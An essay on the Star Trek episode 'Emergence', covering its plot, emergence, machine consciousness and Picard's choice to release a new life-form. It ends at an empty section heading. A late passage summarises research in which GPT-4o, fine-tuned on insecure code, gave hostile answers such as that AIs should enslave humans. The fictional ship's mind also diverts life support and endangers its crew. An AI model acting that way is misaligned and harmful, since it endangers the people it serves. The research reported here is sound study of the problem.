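# Star Trek: The Next Generation's "Emergence" and the starship that becomes a mind

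## The episode and what happens in it

"Emergence" is an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, an American science fiction television series that ran for seven seasons from 1987 to 1994. In the episode, the starship on which the series is set develops a mind that nobody aboard designed or asked for. The mind takes over the engines, builds a living thing in a cargo bay and nearly suffocates the crew in its hurry to finish. It then vanishes, and the living thing flies off into space.

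The starship is the 24th-century USS Enterprise. Its crew serve in Starfleet, the exploration and defence service of the United Federation of Planets, an alliance of worlds that includes Earth. Part of their mission is to seek out new forms of life, and by the last season they have met some unusual ones. Trek.fm's *Emergence*, the page for a podcast discussion of the episode, lists the exocomps (small repair machines that may be alive), a giant crystalline creature and a living spacecraft called Gomtuu. The crew have not yet dealt with life that starts in their own ship's wiring.

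Captain Jean-Luc Picard commands the Enterprise, and William Riker is the first officer. Data, the second officer, is an android with an artificial "positronic" brain. He studies human beings partly by acting in plays. Geordi La Forge is the chief engineer and does most of the technical investigation in this episode. Deanna Troi is the ship's counselor, in effect its psychologist. Worf runs security, and Beverly Crusher is the doctor.

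Much of the action happens in a holodeck, a room on the ship that produces solid, interactive simulations of places and people. The crew use holodecks mostly for recreation, walking around inside programs such as a detective story or a Western. Safety controls normally keep a simulated bullet from doing real harm. Holodecks malfunction often in the series, and one had already produced a thinking being by accident, a version of Sherlock Holmes's enemy Moriarty. Keith DeCandido, reviewing "Emergence" in Reactor's *Star Trek* (2013), cites Moriarty as the obvious precedent.

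"Emergence" is episode 23 of season 7, followed only by "Preemptive Strike" and the finale, "All Good Things...". Brannon Braga wrote the story, Joe Menosky wrote the teleplay, and Cliff Bole directed his twenty-fifth and last episode of the series. The character actor David Huddleston plays a train conductor, the main guest role. Vinny Argiro plays a gangster and Thomas Kopache the train's engineer. The episode first aired on 9 May 1994, according to both Reactor and Jammer's Reviews' *Emergence*. Other listings range from the week of 7 May, in Memory Beta's *Emergence*, to 14 May, in Erickson's *Star Trek*. The dates differ because Paramount sold the series to local stations, and each station picked its own day.

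### The ship's intelligence and the thing it builds

Two new things emerge in this episode, and summaries often confuse them. One is the ship's intelligence, a mind that forms when previously separate systems of the Enterprise link up. It has no body apart from the ship. It steers the ship, defends itself, and reveals some of its purposes through the holodeck. The other is the new life-form, a separate object that the ship's intelligence assembles in Cargo Bay Five. The object grows, fades, recovers and leaves. It never flies the ship or attacks anyone, and the crew learn very little about it.

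In his final log entry, which Memory Beta reproduces, Picard distinguishes the intelligence from the object it made. He records that "all traces of the emergent intelligence are gone" and that "the object it created has disappeared into space." The *Tambor Beta-6* entry in the fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha makes the same distinction, saying that the new circuitry created the life-form.

Reviewers are less careful to distinguish the ship's intelligence from the life-form it creates. Samantha Quinn, in Doux Reviews' *Star Trek The Next Generation* (2019), worries that the new being will use lethal force when threatened, cares about the crew only as a means to its own creation, and built its imagination on a human template, but these traits all belong to the ship's intelligence. The plot summary in TrekToday's *Retro Review* contains a smaller error of the same kind, since the particles it describes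 the "emerging intelligence" as needing feed the object in the cargo bay. The distinction matters because everything the crew learn about the new mind's behavior comes from the ship's intelligence, which is gone by the time anyone has to wonder what the life-form will do.

### The ship starts to act on its own

The first sign of trouble looks like a holodeck malfunction. Data is playing Prospero, the magician of Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, while Picard watches, and a steam train charges through the scene. TrekToday's reviewer says the train injures Picard, but Lynch (1994), in *Emergence*, a review from the time of the broadcast, and DeCandido both describe a near miss. The train comes from a different program, Crusher's re-creation of the Orient Express. Data finds a fault that has joined the two programs, and he takes all the holodecks out of service.

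Meanwhile the Enterprise is looking for planets where the Federation could found colonies. It has recently come through a "magnascopic storm", an invented form of space weather that Data later suggests sparked the ship's intelligence. TrekToday's reviewer doubts that the storm can be the cause, because the train bursts in before the bridge crew discover the storm. Picard's first log entry shows only that the storm is over by the time he mentions it. According to TV Tropes, the ship met the storm before the episode opens and viewers never see it, so it could have come before the train.

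Then the ship goes to warp, or faster than light, without an order. Neither the bridge nor engineering can steer. La Forge prepares an emergency shutdown of the warp core, the reactor that powers the engines, but the ship slows down by itself before the shutdown begins. The crew then discover that a "theta flux distortion", another invented hazard, had been building up at the place they left. According to Lynch, it would have blown the Enterprise apart less than two seconds after the ship departed.

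The ship has saved itself, but no one knows how. Data first guesses that the sensors picked up the danger and triggered a safety feature. La Forge objects that the sensors aren't linked to the engines. The sensors also should not have been able to detect this distortion. The two crawl into a Jefferies tube, one of the ship's maintenance passages, and open a panel. Behind it they find a node, a junction of new circuitry that nobody installed, which connects the sensors to the warp drive and other systems. When La Forge tries to examine it, a force field appears around it. More nodes turn up all over the ship.

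The nodes seem to converge on one of the holodecks, and Riker, Data and Worf go there to try to shut down the new network by depolarizing them. They find the holodeck running, although Data had switched it off. Inside, the Orient Express carries passengers from several unrelated programs, including a knight in armour, a gangster and characters from a Western. According to TrekCore's *Episode Trivia*, seven programs have merged here. That count deserves little weight, because the same list places Prospero's speech in Act VI of *The Tempest*, which has only five acts.

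The passengers don't want the network touched. The conductor demands tickets and interrupts Data's work. The train's engineer rushes in to plead that the visitors are only trying to help, and the gangster shoots him and takes a brick from his overalls. The conductor pulls a cord and the train changes direction. At about the same time, the Enterprise goes to warp for the second time, and La Forge narrowly survives an exploding console. Riker's party gets out of the holodeck, where the gangster's gun can kill because the safety controls are off.

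By now the nodes connect most of the ship's systems directly, bypassing the main computer. Data recognises that the layout resembles a simple neural network and his own positronic brain, and concludes that the Enterprise is forming an intelligence. The crew, who have been repairing a fault until now, start trying to find out what the intelligence wants, and they can ask it only through the people on the train.

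### The object in Cargo Bay Five

Troi therefore goes in with Data and Worf. The gangster still has the brick and is guarding it. Two passengers are putting together a jigsaw puzzle of a kind of helix, which also appears on the gangster's playing cards. The gangster gets off at a stop called Keystone City, walks to a brick wall with a gap in it and pushes the brick into place. He tells Troi and Worf that he is "layin' the foundation".

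As he does so, power surges in Cargo Bay Five. The bay loses its air, and everyone in it has to leave. When La Forge takes a team back in, they find a glowing object with the same helical shape as the puzzle, the cards and the nodes. The ship is building it atom by atom. The object will become the new life-form, though nobody knows that yet.

Meanwhile, Data has reached the holodeck's circuits through a manhole in the simulated street. A taxi tries to run him down, and he holds it off with one hand. When he starts to depolarize the nodes, the whole Enterprise begins to shake, and bricks fall around Troi. La Forge tells him to stop, and when he does, the ship settles. La Forge takes this to mean the ship is protecting the object in the cargo bay.

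The crew have now tried force twice and failed both times. Picard decides to go along with the new intelligence, partly out of respect for it and partly in the hope of getting some control back. Troi, Data and Worf board the train again, this time with tickets to its final stop, Vertiform City. The conductor mentions engine trouble, and Worf volunteers to shovel coal. The coal feeds a simulated steam engine on the holodeck, and the Enterprise itself flies faster.

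Vertiform City turns out to be Tambor Beta-6, a white dwarf, which is the small, dense remnant of a burnt-out star. The ship uses its tractor beam, a device that normally tows other vessels, to draw vertion particles from the star. The object needs these fictional particles to be complete. It grows quickly and becomes more intricate.

In TrekCore's *Episode Synopsis*, a copy of the official StarTrek.com summary, power and life support return just before this, as soon as Troi's party starts to cooperate. Lynch and DeCandido put the loss of life support later, on the ship's second journey. Their order makes more sense, because only the second journey is so long that the ship drains everything else to make it.

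Then the star runs out of vertions, and the object dims. On the train, the conductor cries that they have been on the wrong track all along and pulls the emergency brake. The train derails, and the entire Enterprise shuts down. In the cargo bay, La Forge tells Picard that the object has begun to give off energy as a living thing would, and that it will die without more particles.

When Picard chooses to cooperate, the only new being the crew know about is the ship's intelligence. The life-form becomes part of the argument later, when the crew are already helping to create it.

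### Two hours of air

The ship's systems come back, and the Enterprise sets off at warp 9, close to its top speed, for another white dwarf in the Cordannas system. The conductor announces the new destination as New Vertiform City. To maintain this speed, the ship's intelligence diverts all available power to the engines, including power for life support. In Lynch's account, the crew have two hours of oxygen.

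That is nowhere near enough. The nebula where the crew eventually solve the problem is about twelve hours short of Cordannas at warp 9, according to DITL, a *Star Trek* reference site. Everyone aboard would have died long before the ship arrived. The intelligence makes no threats or demands, and the crew's deaths would be a side effect of getting to the star as fast as possible.

La Forge thinks he can manufacture vertion particles closer by. The MacPherson Nebula, a cloud of debris from an exploded star, is within reach, and a modified torpedo might set off the right reaction inside it, but the crew cannot steer the ship there. Data, Worf and Troi head for the train's engine, and the passengers block them. Troi persuades the passengers that the three want to help, and they agree to let one person through. Data goes, since gunfire is least likely to hurt him. He insists that he knows a shorter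 route to New Vertiform City. The gangster objects, but the conductor gives way and lets Data drive.

Data is roughly right that the nebula will give the ship's intelligence what it wants sooner than Cordannas would. After both attempts to shut the intelligence down fail, the crew persuade it to give back the helm, which they then use to finish its project.

With Data at the train's controls, the Enterprise reaches the nebula. La Forge's torpedo detonates and produces large amounts of vertions, and the object in the cargo bay absorbs them and becomes fully active. It rises and passes through the ship's walls into space. On the train, the passengers celebrate their arrival. Then the nodes throughout the ship go dead, the Orient Express and everyone on it disappear, and the crew regains control of the ship.

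The intelligence stops when its work is complete and, so far as anyone aboard can tell, does not travel with the life-form. The Enterprise goes back to being an ordinary ship. In the last scene, Data tells Picard that they have released the life-form without knowing whether it is dangerous. Picard answers that he trusts it because the intelligence that made it grew out of the crew's records and experiences.

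## How the episode shows a mind forming in the ship

Picard's answer assumes that the Enterprise formed an intelligence. Data makes most of the argument for this to the senior officers in the conference room, after the ship's second unordered jump to warp.

He starts with the wiring, which looks to him like a neural network. In a brain or Data's positronic equivalent, each unit does something very simple, and what the whole can do depends on how the units connect. The Enterprise always had capable parts, and the nodes connected them in the ways they had lacked.

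Data then points to the computer's existing ability to see, talk and even reproduce, which, according to TrekCore's synopsis, he believes somehow let it learn to think for itself. The claim that it can reproduce is doubtful. A reader commenting at Reactor recalls Crusher comparing reproduction to the work of the replicators, the machines that make food and equipment on request, and complains that making things isn't reproducing. The novelist Christopher L. Bennett replies that replicators are more like a body synthesizing nutrients for its cells. That seems right, since a replicator that makes a cup of tea has not made another replicator. But Data doesn't need the comparison, only a ship that takes in information, acts on it and can build things.

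The last step gives the episode its title. Data says that complex systems sometimes behave in ways nobody could predict. Someone could describe the human brain in terms of its cells and chemistry, but, as Doux Reviews quotes him, "that description does not explain human consciousness". He concludes that consciousness is an emergent property, meaning one that a whole system has but none of its parts has alone. La Forge paraphrases this as something "more than the sum of its parts".

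People quote this speech more than any other part of Data's argument, though it gives his conclusion the least support. Other starships also have sensors, engines and replicators, and the crew know of none that has started thinking. The nodes are what make this ship different, so the argument has to depend on the wiring. The speech instead addresses the doubt that a ship could think at all. Lynch describes its role about right when he writes that the concept lets the crew "justify the possibility". Data says only that the Enterprise "may be forming an intelligence", and he moves between intelligence and consciousness without arguing that one leads to the other.

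### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers use "emergence" for two different ideas. A property is weakly emergent if it is hard to predict from the parts but the parts still explain it. In a traffic jam, for example, one driver on a busy road brakes, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and soon the jam is travelling backwards along the road although every car in it is moving forwards. Anyone who knows how drivers react can reproduce the jam in a simulation, so their reactions fully explain it.

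Prediction is difficult because someone usually has to run the simulation. Runestone Academy's *Emergence*, a textbook section on complex systems, explains that some systems have a formula that gives the answer for any future time with the same amount of work. A simulation takes longer the further ahead it runs, and for many systems nobody can compute a reliable prediction beyond a certain point.

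A property is strongly emergent if the parts don't explain it even in principle. No example is accepted by everyone, but the usual candidate is conscious experience. Suppose a scientist knows what every cell in a person's brain does while that person drinks coffee. On the strong view, she still couldn't work out from those facts what coffee tastes like, or why it tastes of anything. Skeptics reply that she doesn't know enough yet. The Runestone textbook mentions people who think "emergence" is only another name for ignorance. On their view, consciousness would stop being emergent once someone explained it.

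Data's words clearly support weak emergence and only lean towards strong emergence. His remark about unpredictable behavior and La Forge's paraphrase would also describe a traffic jam. His remark about the brain goes further, because he says that a description of the cells leaves consciousness unexplained. But he doesn't say that no description could ever explain it, which is what the strong view requires.

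The episode's best example of emergence is also of the weak kind. The linked systems detected the theta flux distortion, which nobody had designed the sensors to pick up. A viewer commenting at Jammer's Reviews finds it far too convenient that an undetectable hazard appeared just when something aboard had become able to detect it. The timing is convenient, but the detection is what weak emergence would look like in a starship, if the hazard showed up only when the nodes combined readings from different systems.

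### The holodeck as the ship's thinking

Wiring can suggest that a mind is possible, but the crew rely on the holodeck to learn what it is thinking. Boudinot's *10 Times The Computer Went Bonkers on Star Trek*, an article on the official site, says that the Orient Express program lets them explore the ship's "thoughts". TV Tropes calls the program the ship's subconscious, and Brannon Braga, who wrote the story, spoke of subconscious elements of a psyche. The evidence for these descriptions is that events on the train keep matching events on the ship.

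| On the train | On the Enterprise | How the two connect |
|---|---|---|
| The gangster shoots the engineer, and the conductor pulls a cord to turn the train | A navigational relay overloads, and the ship jumps to warp | They happen together, and nobody establishes which causes which |
| The gangster lays his brick in a wall in Keystone City | Power surges in Cargo Bay Five, where the object starts to form | They happen together, and the brick seems to stand for the start of construction |
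| Worf shovels coal into the engine | The ship flies faster | Worf's action on the train affects the ship |
| The conductor pulls the emergency brake, and the train derails | The whole ship shuts down | The star runs out of particles, the conductor reacts, and the brake stops the ship |
| The conductor announces New Vertiform City | The ship heads for a second white dwarf at warp 9 | The train's new destination stands for the ship's |

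Five matches are hard to dismiss as luck, and smaller details fit as well. In Lynch's account, a passenger tells Troi that Vertiform City has a restaurant with unlimited good food, and the ship then arrives at a star and starts feeding the object.

The ship and the holodeck program affect each other, since the empty star upsets the conductor and Worf's coal speeds up the ship. DeCandido writes at Reactor that the coal improves warp power "somehow", and several of his readers can't see how it would. The episode never explains this, but the nodes suggest an answer. They connect the holodeck to the engines, so a change in the program can act as a signal. The coal supplies no energy and works more like a car's accelerator pedal.

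The holodeck is part of the system that makes the ship's decisions. If the train only depicted decisions the network made elsewhere, derailing it would not affect the ship, and Data could not change the ship's course by driving it.

### Who the passengers are

Troi suggests that the characters on the train represent particular parts of the ship, and fans have been trying to work out which ones ever since. In her review at Doux Reviews, Quinn matches the gangster to the weapons, the engineer to navigation, the conductor to the main computer and the knight to the defenses. She guesses that the farmer represents the replicators, and she has no idea who the woman is. The newsletter review *Emergence* leaves the farmer unexplained as well.

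A viewer on Jammer's Reviews raises a sharper problem. If the engineer stands for the engines, the engines should fail when the gangster shoots him, but the ship goes to warp instead. The viewer concludes that Troi was wrong.

Quinn's version avoids this problem. If the engineer represents navigation, his death matches the relay that blows up in La Forge's face at about the same time. It would also explain his last words, in which he wants the passengers to leave Riker's party alone and protests that they are hijacking the train. He could be the part of the ship that still answers to the crew, and the shooting could be the moment when the rest of the network overrules it. Nobody in the episode says so, but this reading fits better than the one in which he represents the engines.

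Other scenes don't fit any list. The knight cuts out paper dolls, and a passenger keeps hitting him with a gold chalice. A gunslinger plays cards while tied up. Viewers can invent a meaning for each of these, which is a reason to be wary of matching characters to parts of the ship at all. When two careful viewers can match the same character to different parts, the matches prove very little. The timing of events is much better evidence, because it doesn't depend on which part of the ship the engineer represents.

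In the comments at Reactor, Bennett raises a more basic objection. He likes the idea of emergent consciousness in a computer network, but he finds it contrived that holodeck characters represent the network's thinking so literally. Emergent behavior may leave no trace at the level of the parts. Someone who follows a single bee can't work out what the colony is doing, and likewise a single system on the ship shouldn't know the plan. Yet the gangster, who supposedly represents only the weapons, knows that his brick is precious and that everything begins in Keystone City. So Troi's reading, taken literally, conflicts with Data's theory.

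The best reply is that the mind's parts are the sensors, the engines and the other systems, not the passengers. The whole network produces the train, as a sleeping brain produces a dream. A person can dream about their legs even though the legs aren't aware of the dream. Bennett partly accepts this, since he likes the idea of the holodeck as the ship's subconscious and grants that a television story needed some such device.

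Troi also says, in Lynch's summary, that the characters are not fully aware of what they are, so nobody can reason with them. But reasoning with them does work later, when she persuades the passengers to let Data through and Data persuades the conductor to change the route.

### What set it off

TrekCore's trivia list states as fact that the magnascopic storm created the nodes, but TV Tropes reports this as Data's theory. Quinn says that the episode never fully explains why or how this happens.

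These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Data's idea that the storm was the trigger is the only one the crew have, and nobody tests it, so it remains a guess. Even if he is right, the storm explains only why the nodes began to grow. Emergence explains at most how a ship could come to think. Neither explains why the resulting mind was so set on making a glowing helix, and the crew never find out.

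Some viewers have filled the gap with an outside cause. While watching, Lynch and his friends guessed that a life-form in the storm had taken over the ship in order to reproduce, and he noted afterwards that nothing in the episode had ruled this out. A viewer at Jammer's Reviews similarly calls the ship an incubator, and thinks that whatever caused the new life-form, it wasn't the Enterprise's idea. An outside cause would explain why the network has a purpose from the start, why it vanishes once the object leaves, and even why the nodes share the object's shape.

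But it isn't strange for a child to resemble its parent, and an emergent mind would also vanish if the links that sustained it went dead. The incubator theory also requires an unseen species that somehow evolved to breed in the computers of passing starships, which the viewer who proposed it admits is a puzzle. Picard's closing speech goes against the theory by tracing the intelligence to the crew, but he has no special evidence. The passengers do come from the crew's holodeck programs, but an outsider using that holodeck would have found the same programs there.

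Other viewers look for a cause in earlier events. One at Jammer's Reviews lists what had happened to the ship's computer over seven years, including holding Picard's disembodied mind, creating Moriarty and catching an alien computer virus, and says it would have been surprising if the computer hadn't come to life. Data's explanation doesn't depend on this history, but it would help explain why the storm had such an effect on this particular ship.

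The dialogue makes clear that the crew believe the mind formed out of the ship's own systems. They consider the storm a plausible trigger, but they have no explanation for the mind's purpose.

### Is the ship's intelligence conscious?

Boudinot writes that the Enterprise gains sentience, and DeCandido calls the result an emergent consciousness. Both go further than Data, who says only that the ship "may be forming an intelligence".

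The signs that a mind is forming are all in the ship's behavior. It protects itself, first by jumping away from the distortion. It pursues a goal, finding another star when the first one fails. It accepts help from Worf with the coal and later from Data with the route.

Self-protection is the weakest of these signs. Data first guessed that an automatic safety feature had caused the jump, and a fuse protects a house without being aware of anything. The ship's intelligence also doesn't seem to value its own survival for its own sake. In a line on TrekCore's *Episode Quotes*, Troi says that the ship was "protecting itself again" when it shook, and that it intends to continue whatever it is doing. La Forge thinks it was protecting the object, and the ending supports him, since the network shuts down without resistance once the object is safe.

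Accepting help is more impressive, because the conductor has to weigh Data's offer against the gangster's objections. But holodeck characters could hold a conversation long before the nodes appeared, and the conductor's bargaining may come from ordinary recreational software, although his decision also turns the ship, which is new.

The Enterprise's computer talks to the crew all day, but the ship's intelligence never uses that voice to speak for itself. It never says what it is, or even that it exists. Lynch thought it was a pity that the ship never really realizes it is a ship. To him it seemed more like something possessed, with just enough intelligence to carry out its mission.

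*Star Trek* had already put a machine through a test of this kind in the second-season episode "The Measure of a Man". The scientist Bruce Maddox wants to take Data apart to build more androids like him, and a hearing must decide whether Data is Starfleet's property. The technology writer Caddy notes that Maddox insists throughout that Data is not sentient. Reactor recounts that Riker, made to argue Maddox's side, removes Data's forearm and then switches him off. When Picard asks what sentience requires, Maddox names intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness.

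Maddox defines intelligence as the ability to learn, to understand and to cope with new situations. The ship meets this definition, but only modestly. When a star has no vertions, the ship can think only of flying to another one. A viewer at Jammer's Reviews points out that La Forge thinks of making vertions in the nebula, while the ship, with all its scientific records, does not.

Data shows self-awareness at the hearing by telling the court where he is, what the hearing will decide and what he stands to lose. The ship's intelligence does nothing like this. The closest it comes is the train, a sort of model of the ship with an engine, a crew and a destination. But nobody on the train knows it stands for a starship, and Troi remarks that the characters don't know what they are, which also counts against self-awareness.

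At the hearing, the judge, Phillipa Louvois, rules that Data isn't property but doesn't decide whether he is conscious. A test that couldn't establish consciousness in Data, who can answer questions about himself, won't establish it in the Enterprise.

Moriarty would do much better. As Boudinot recalls, La Forge asked the computer for a Sherlock Holmes mystery that Data couldn't solve, and it created an opponent who could think for himself. Moriarty tells Picard that he is aware of his own consciousness, and he wants to leave the holodeck. Nobody meant to create a conscious being in either case, but Moriarty came from a spoken request, while the ship's intelligence formed without one. That makes the ship the purer example of emergence, though there is much less reason to think that it is conscious.

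A reader at Reactor says that the Enterprise behaves "more like a salmon than a sentient being". The comparison is a good one, since a salmon swims to a particular kind of place, exhausts itself on the way, spawns and dies, and the ship does much the same. One reply is that Data persuades the conductor to go to the nebula, whereas nobody can talk a salmon into taking a different river. This helps only if Data persuaded the new mind itself and not just the holodeck's software. A better reply is that a salmon may well be conscious. It can't describe itself or plan for next year, but many biologists think that fish feel pain. So the comparison is a strong reason to doubt that the ship's intelligence is a person, but a fairly weak reason to doubt that it feels anything.

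Researchers now face a version of this problem with real AI systems, and some would start where Data did, with the wiring. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derive indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and check a system's internal workings for them. They put less weight on behavior, because an AI trained on human writing can talk like a conscious being whether or not it is one. The episode is about thirty years older than this work, so any match is a coincidence. On one theory, consciousness arises when a limited central "workspace" broadcasts information to many specialized systems. The nodes do spread information between systems, although nobody finds a central bottleneck. Another indicator is flexible pursuit of goals, and the ship shows some of this. Other theories tie consciousness to monitoring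 one's own mental states, which the Enterprise shows no sign of doing. Each indicator only makes consciousness somewhat more or less likely. To get further, La Forge would have needed a full map of the nodes while they were still working.

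## Picard's decision to let the new life-form develop

Picard makes several small decisions about the new life-form rather than a single one, and he makes the first before anyone suspects that the ship can think. He is already helping to build the object in the cargo bay when he learns that it is alive.

### From shutting the network down to helping it

Picard's first order is to shut down the warp core, after the ship jumps to warp and nobody can steer it. Most captains would do the same with a runaway ship and no sign of a mind. But the crew is lucky that La Forge couldn't block the jump, which saved everyone aboard with 1.7 seconds to spare, according to the blog review *7-23. Emergence* (2014). That gives the crew a practical reason to be careful with the new circuits, whatever they turn out to be.

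The crew try to switch the nodes off. When Data first starts depolarizing them, he and Riker know that the nodes connect the sensors to the engines and protect themselves with force fields, but nobody has yet suggested that they form a mind. The crew could have studied the nodes for longer, but a ship they can't control is dangerous, and trying to regain control is reasonable. The passengers stop Data, a relay explodes in front of La Forge, and the ship goes to warp again. It might have done so anyway, but the attempt clearly doesn't help.

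The second attempt is harder to defend, because by then Data has told the senior officers that the ship may be forming an intelligence. Troi goes into the holodeck to find out what it wants, and during the same visit Data climbs down a manhole and tries again to shut it off. If his theory is right, he may be killing the mind Troi is trying to understand. In Reactor's detailed recap, nobody objects. Data stops only because the ship is shaking badly enough to endanger everyone aboard.

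TV Tropes quotes Picard as saying that the crew owe an emerging intelligence "the same respect as any other being". Its summary combines Troi's first two visits, so it isn't clear which visit this comes before. If he said it before the first, Data went to depolarize the ship even though Picard had said it deserved respect.

After the second failure, Troi suggests that the ship is building something and that the characters on the train stand for parts of the ship. It is less clear who first proposes helping them. DeCandido credits Picard with the idea. In the official synopsis at TrekCore, Picard encourages Troi to interact with the characters again in the hope of gaining control. Either way, the plan needs Picard's approval, and he gives it.

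A viewer at Jammer's Reviews thinks Picard had an easier option, and complains that La Forge knows how to turn everything off but doesn't do it. The complaint is partly fair, since La Forge had prepared to shut down the warp core during the first jump. But by this stage the nodes control most of the ship, and the last attempt to interfere with them shook it violently. Cutting the power might have worked, but it might also have killed people, so helping the life-form was the safer thing to try first.

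The crew learn that the object is alive only after the first white dwarf runs out of vertion particles. The ship has shut down, and La Forge says the object will die without more of them. For a moment, Picard could let it die by doing nothing. Then the ship sets off for the second star by itself and life support loses power, so he no longer has that option.

### What Picard had to do and what he chose to do

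At this point the crew can't survive the trip to Cordannas and have no safe way to turn the network off. La Forge plans to make vertion particles in the nebula, which would give the ship's intelligence what it wants in time to save the crew. TrekCore's synopsis calls an artificial source of particles "their only hope".

According to TV Tropes, a ship as big as the Enterprise holds enough air for everyone to survive for more than a day without life support. The crew reach the nebula within their two hours, and Cordannas is about twelve hours further on, so on those figures they could have waited. But the characters believe they have only two hours, and it's only fair to judge them by that belief.

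Picard has almost no choice but to finish the life-form. Once Data is driving the train, he could in principle take the Enterprise somewhere else, but the conductor let him drive only because he promised a shortcut to New Vertiform City. Going anywhere else would mean breaking that promise while the air is running out, and the conductor has already stopped the whole ship once with the emergency brake.

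Picard made only two real choices. He cooperated before the air became a problem, when he could have kept trying force, and at the end he let the life-form go. It passes straight through the walls and may have been too fast to catch, but the crew get their ship back at about the same time, and they could have tried to follow it, scan it, send it a message or fire on it. The shortage of air explains why they helped to complete the life-form, but not why they made no effort to find out where it was going.

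### Data's question

Data does much of the hands-on work, both in trying to stop the life-form and in helping it. He tries twice to depolarize the nodes, and later he drives the train to the place where the crew can finish creating the life-form. He does not decide what should happen to it in either case. He stops the second attempt when La Forge tells him to, and he takes the train's controls to carry out La Forge's plan. Picard is responsible for the decision, so Data brings his question to him.

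According to TV Tropes, Data comes to invite Picard to a recital and, before leaving, asks why the captain let the ship create the entity and send it off when nobody knew its nature. DeCandido thinks that Data's question identifies the biggest problem with the whole story.

The scene from *The Tempest* that Data plans to perform is an awkward choice for a conversation about trust. Prospero's daughter Miranda, who has grown up on an island, sees a crowd of other people for the first time, and Picard quotes her delighted line about a "brave new world". The crowd includes the uncle who stole her father's dukedom, and Prospero answers drily, "'Tis new to thee." Picard at least tries to judge the life-form by where it came from, while Miranda judges the strangers by how wonderful they look.

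### Picard's argument

In a quotation on TrekCore, Picard says that the intelligence came from the crew as well as from the ship's systems, citing mission records, personal logs, holodeck programs and "our fantasies". If the crew's experiences have been honorable, he asks, "can't we trust that the sum of those experiences will be the same?"

The speech leaves out a step about how the life-form relates to the intelligence that built it. With that filled in, the argument goes like this:

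1. The ship's intelligence formed out of the crew's records, logs, programs and fantasies.
2. The experiences in that material were honorable.
3. A mind formed out of honorable experiences will itself be honorable.
4. The new life-form takes after the intelligence that built it.
5. So the crew can trust the new life-form.

Picard is partly right about where the intelligence came from, since the passengers on the train and the gangster material come from the crew's holodeck programs. There's much less evidence that it used the mission records or personal logs. The nodes bypassed the main computer, where those are presumably stored. The intelligence also never thought of making vertions in a nebula, which is surprising if it had absorbed seven years of the crew solving problems like this one. TrekToday's reviewer makes a related complaint, that if Picard hopes the ship absorbed the crew's values,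 he must be disappointed by how little imagination it absorbed.

Of the material Picard describes, the mission records are probably honorable, but the holodeck programs may be less so. A viewer at Jammer's Reviews mentions Reginald Barclay, a shy engineer who filled the holodeck with simulations of his crewmates and later erased nearly all of his programs. The comment is half joking, but Picard himself lists fantasies as part of the material, and people don't usually choose their fantasies for being honorable. The material the ship uses on screen includes a man who shoots the train's engineer for siding with the crew.

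Picard could answer that enjoying a gangster story doesn't make anyone a gangster. That's true of people because they know the story is fiction. The bullets on the train could kill, and nobody found out whether the ship's intelligence knew the story was fiction.

The word "honorable" also weakens Picard's argument, because he needs to show that the life-form won't hurt people, and honor is only a rough guide to that. In a comment on the Mission Log podcast's episode *Emergence*, listener Steve Peters asks whether the same thing could happen on a ship belonging to the Klingons or the Cardassians, two of the series' more warlike peoples, and whether the new entity would then be aggressive. Picard's reasoning suggests that it would. But Klingons care about honor more than almost anyone in *Star Trek*, so a Klingon captain could sincerely give Picard's speech word for word, and the Klingons'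 neighbors would still have reason to worry.

Picard's argument is weakest where he moves from the crew's experiences to the character of the mind formed from them. When Data explains how a ship could become conscious, La Forge paraphrases the idea as something that is more than the sum of its parts. Yet at the end Picard trusts the new being because it is the sum of the crew's experiences. If the mind can have properties that none of its parts has, it could be cruel or indifferent even if every log aboard records only decent behavior.

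Picard could make the more modest claim that the mind's origins make it likely to be good but don't guarantee it. The parts still matter in an emergent mind, and if the ship's mind is only weakly emergent, they explain all of it. People similarly expect the children of kind parents to turn out fairly kind, without thinking that anything guarantees it. But that expectation rests on experience with many children, and Picard has almost no experience with minds like this one. The clearest earlier case of a mind that his ship produced by accident is Moriarty, who also came from the computer and a crew member's recreation, and who later took over the Enterprise to get what he wanted.

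Researchers can now test a version of Picard's inference on real AI models, and the results give it only limited support. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes and not mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect almost disappeared when the people in the training examples asked for flawed code to use in a security class. More hopefully, Cameron Tice and colleagues found in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) that adding documents about well-behaved AI to a model's early training made it behave better. So Picard is right that the material matters, but someone who had only read it could easily have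 predicted the wrong result. The comparison has an important weakness, though, because engineers train a language model by adjusting it to imitate text, and nobody knows whether the ship's intelligence learned from the crew's logs in any similar way. Betley's group could also question their model repeatedly, while Picard's life-form had already left.

The inference from the intelligence to the life-form has even less support. The ship built the object atom by atom, and the crew never see the object receive a memory or a value. Another Mission Log listener suggests that the object was a body for the intelligence, which left the ship in it rather than dying. If so, the two are the same mind and no inference is needed, but everything the intelligence did to the crew is then evidence about the life-form too. Picard's log fits this reading as well as the usual one, since it records only that the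 intelligence left no trace on the ship.

### Was it safe to let it go?

Some of that evidence is bad. DeCandido points out that creating the life-form endangered the ship, and he calls Picard's answer a "leap in logic". At Doux Reviews, Quinn worries about the intelligence's use of lethal force and its indifference to the crew, so she describes the new being as a potentially dangerous narcissist "with parent issues". She may be wrong to attribute the intelligence's conduct to its child, but Picard could hardly object, because he makes the same inference when he attributes the crew's honor to the new being.

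The intelligence saved everyone aboard from the theta flux distortion, but this counts less in its favor than it seems to, because it was inside the ship and would have died too. The trip to Cordannas is a better test because the intelligence's goal conflicted with the crew's needs, and it took power from life support. It may not have understood that this could kill them, but it was dangerous either way.

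The life-form's willingness to accept help is more encouraging. The conductor had good reason to distrust Data, who had twice tried to shut the network down, but he still handed over the controls when Data offered a shorter route. Others can negotiate with a being that accepts a good offer from a former enemy. Picard doesn't mention this in his speech, though it is better evidence than anything he says there.

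Picard also had no good reason to destroy the life-form. It had attacked nobody, and not knowing what something is doesn't justify killing it. Quinn herself accepts that the crew had to support the new being, since seeking out new life is their job. But this argument only rules out destroying it. TrekToday's reviewer asks why Picard wasn't more curious before sending it out into the universe unsupervised, and what Picard says to Data doesn't answer that question.

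### The exocomps and the nanites

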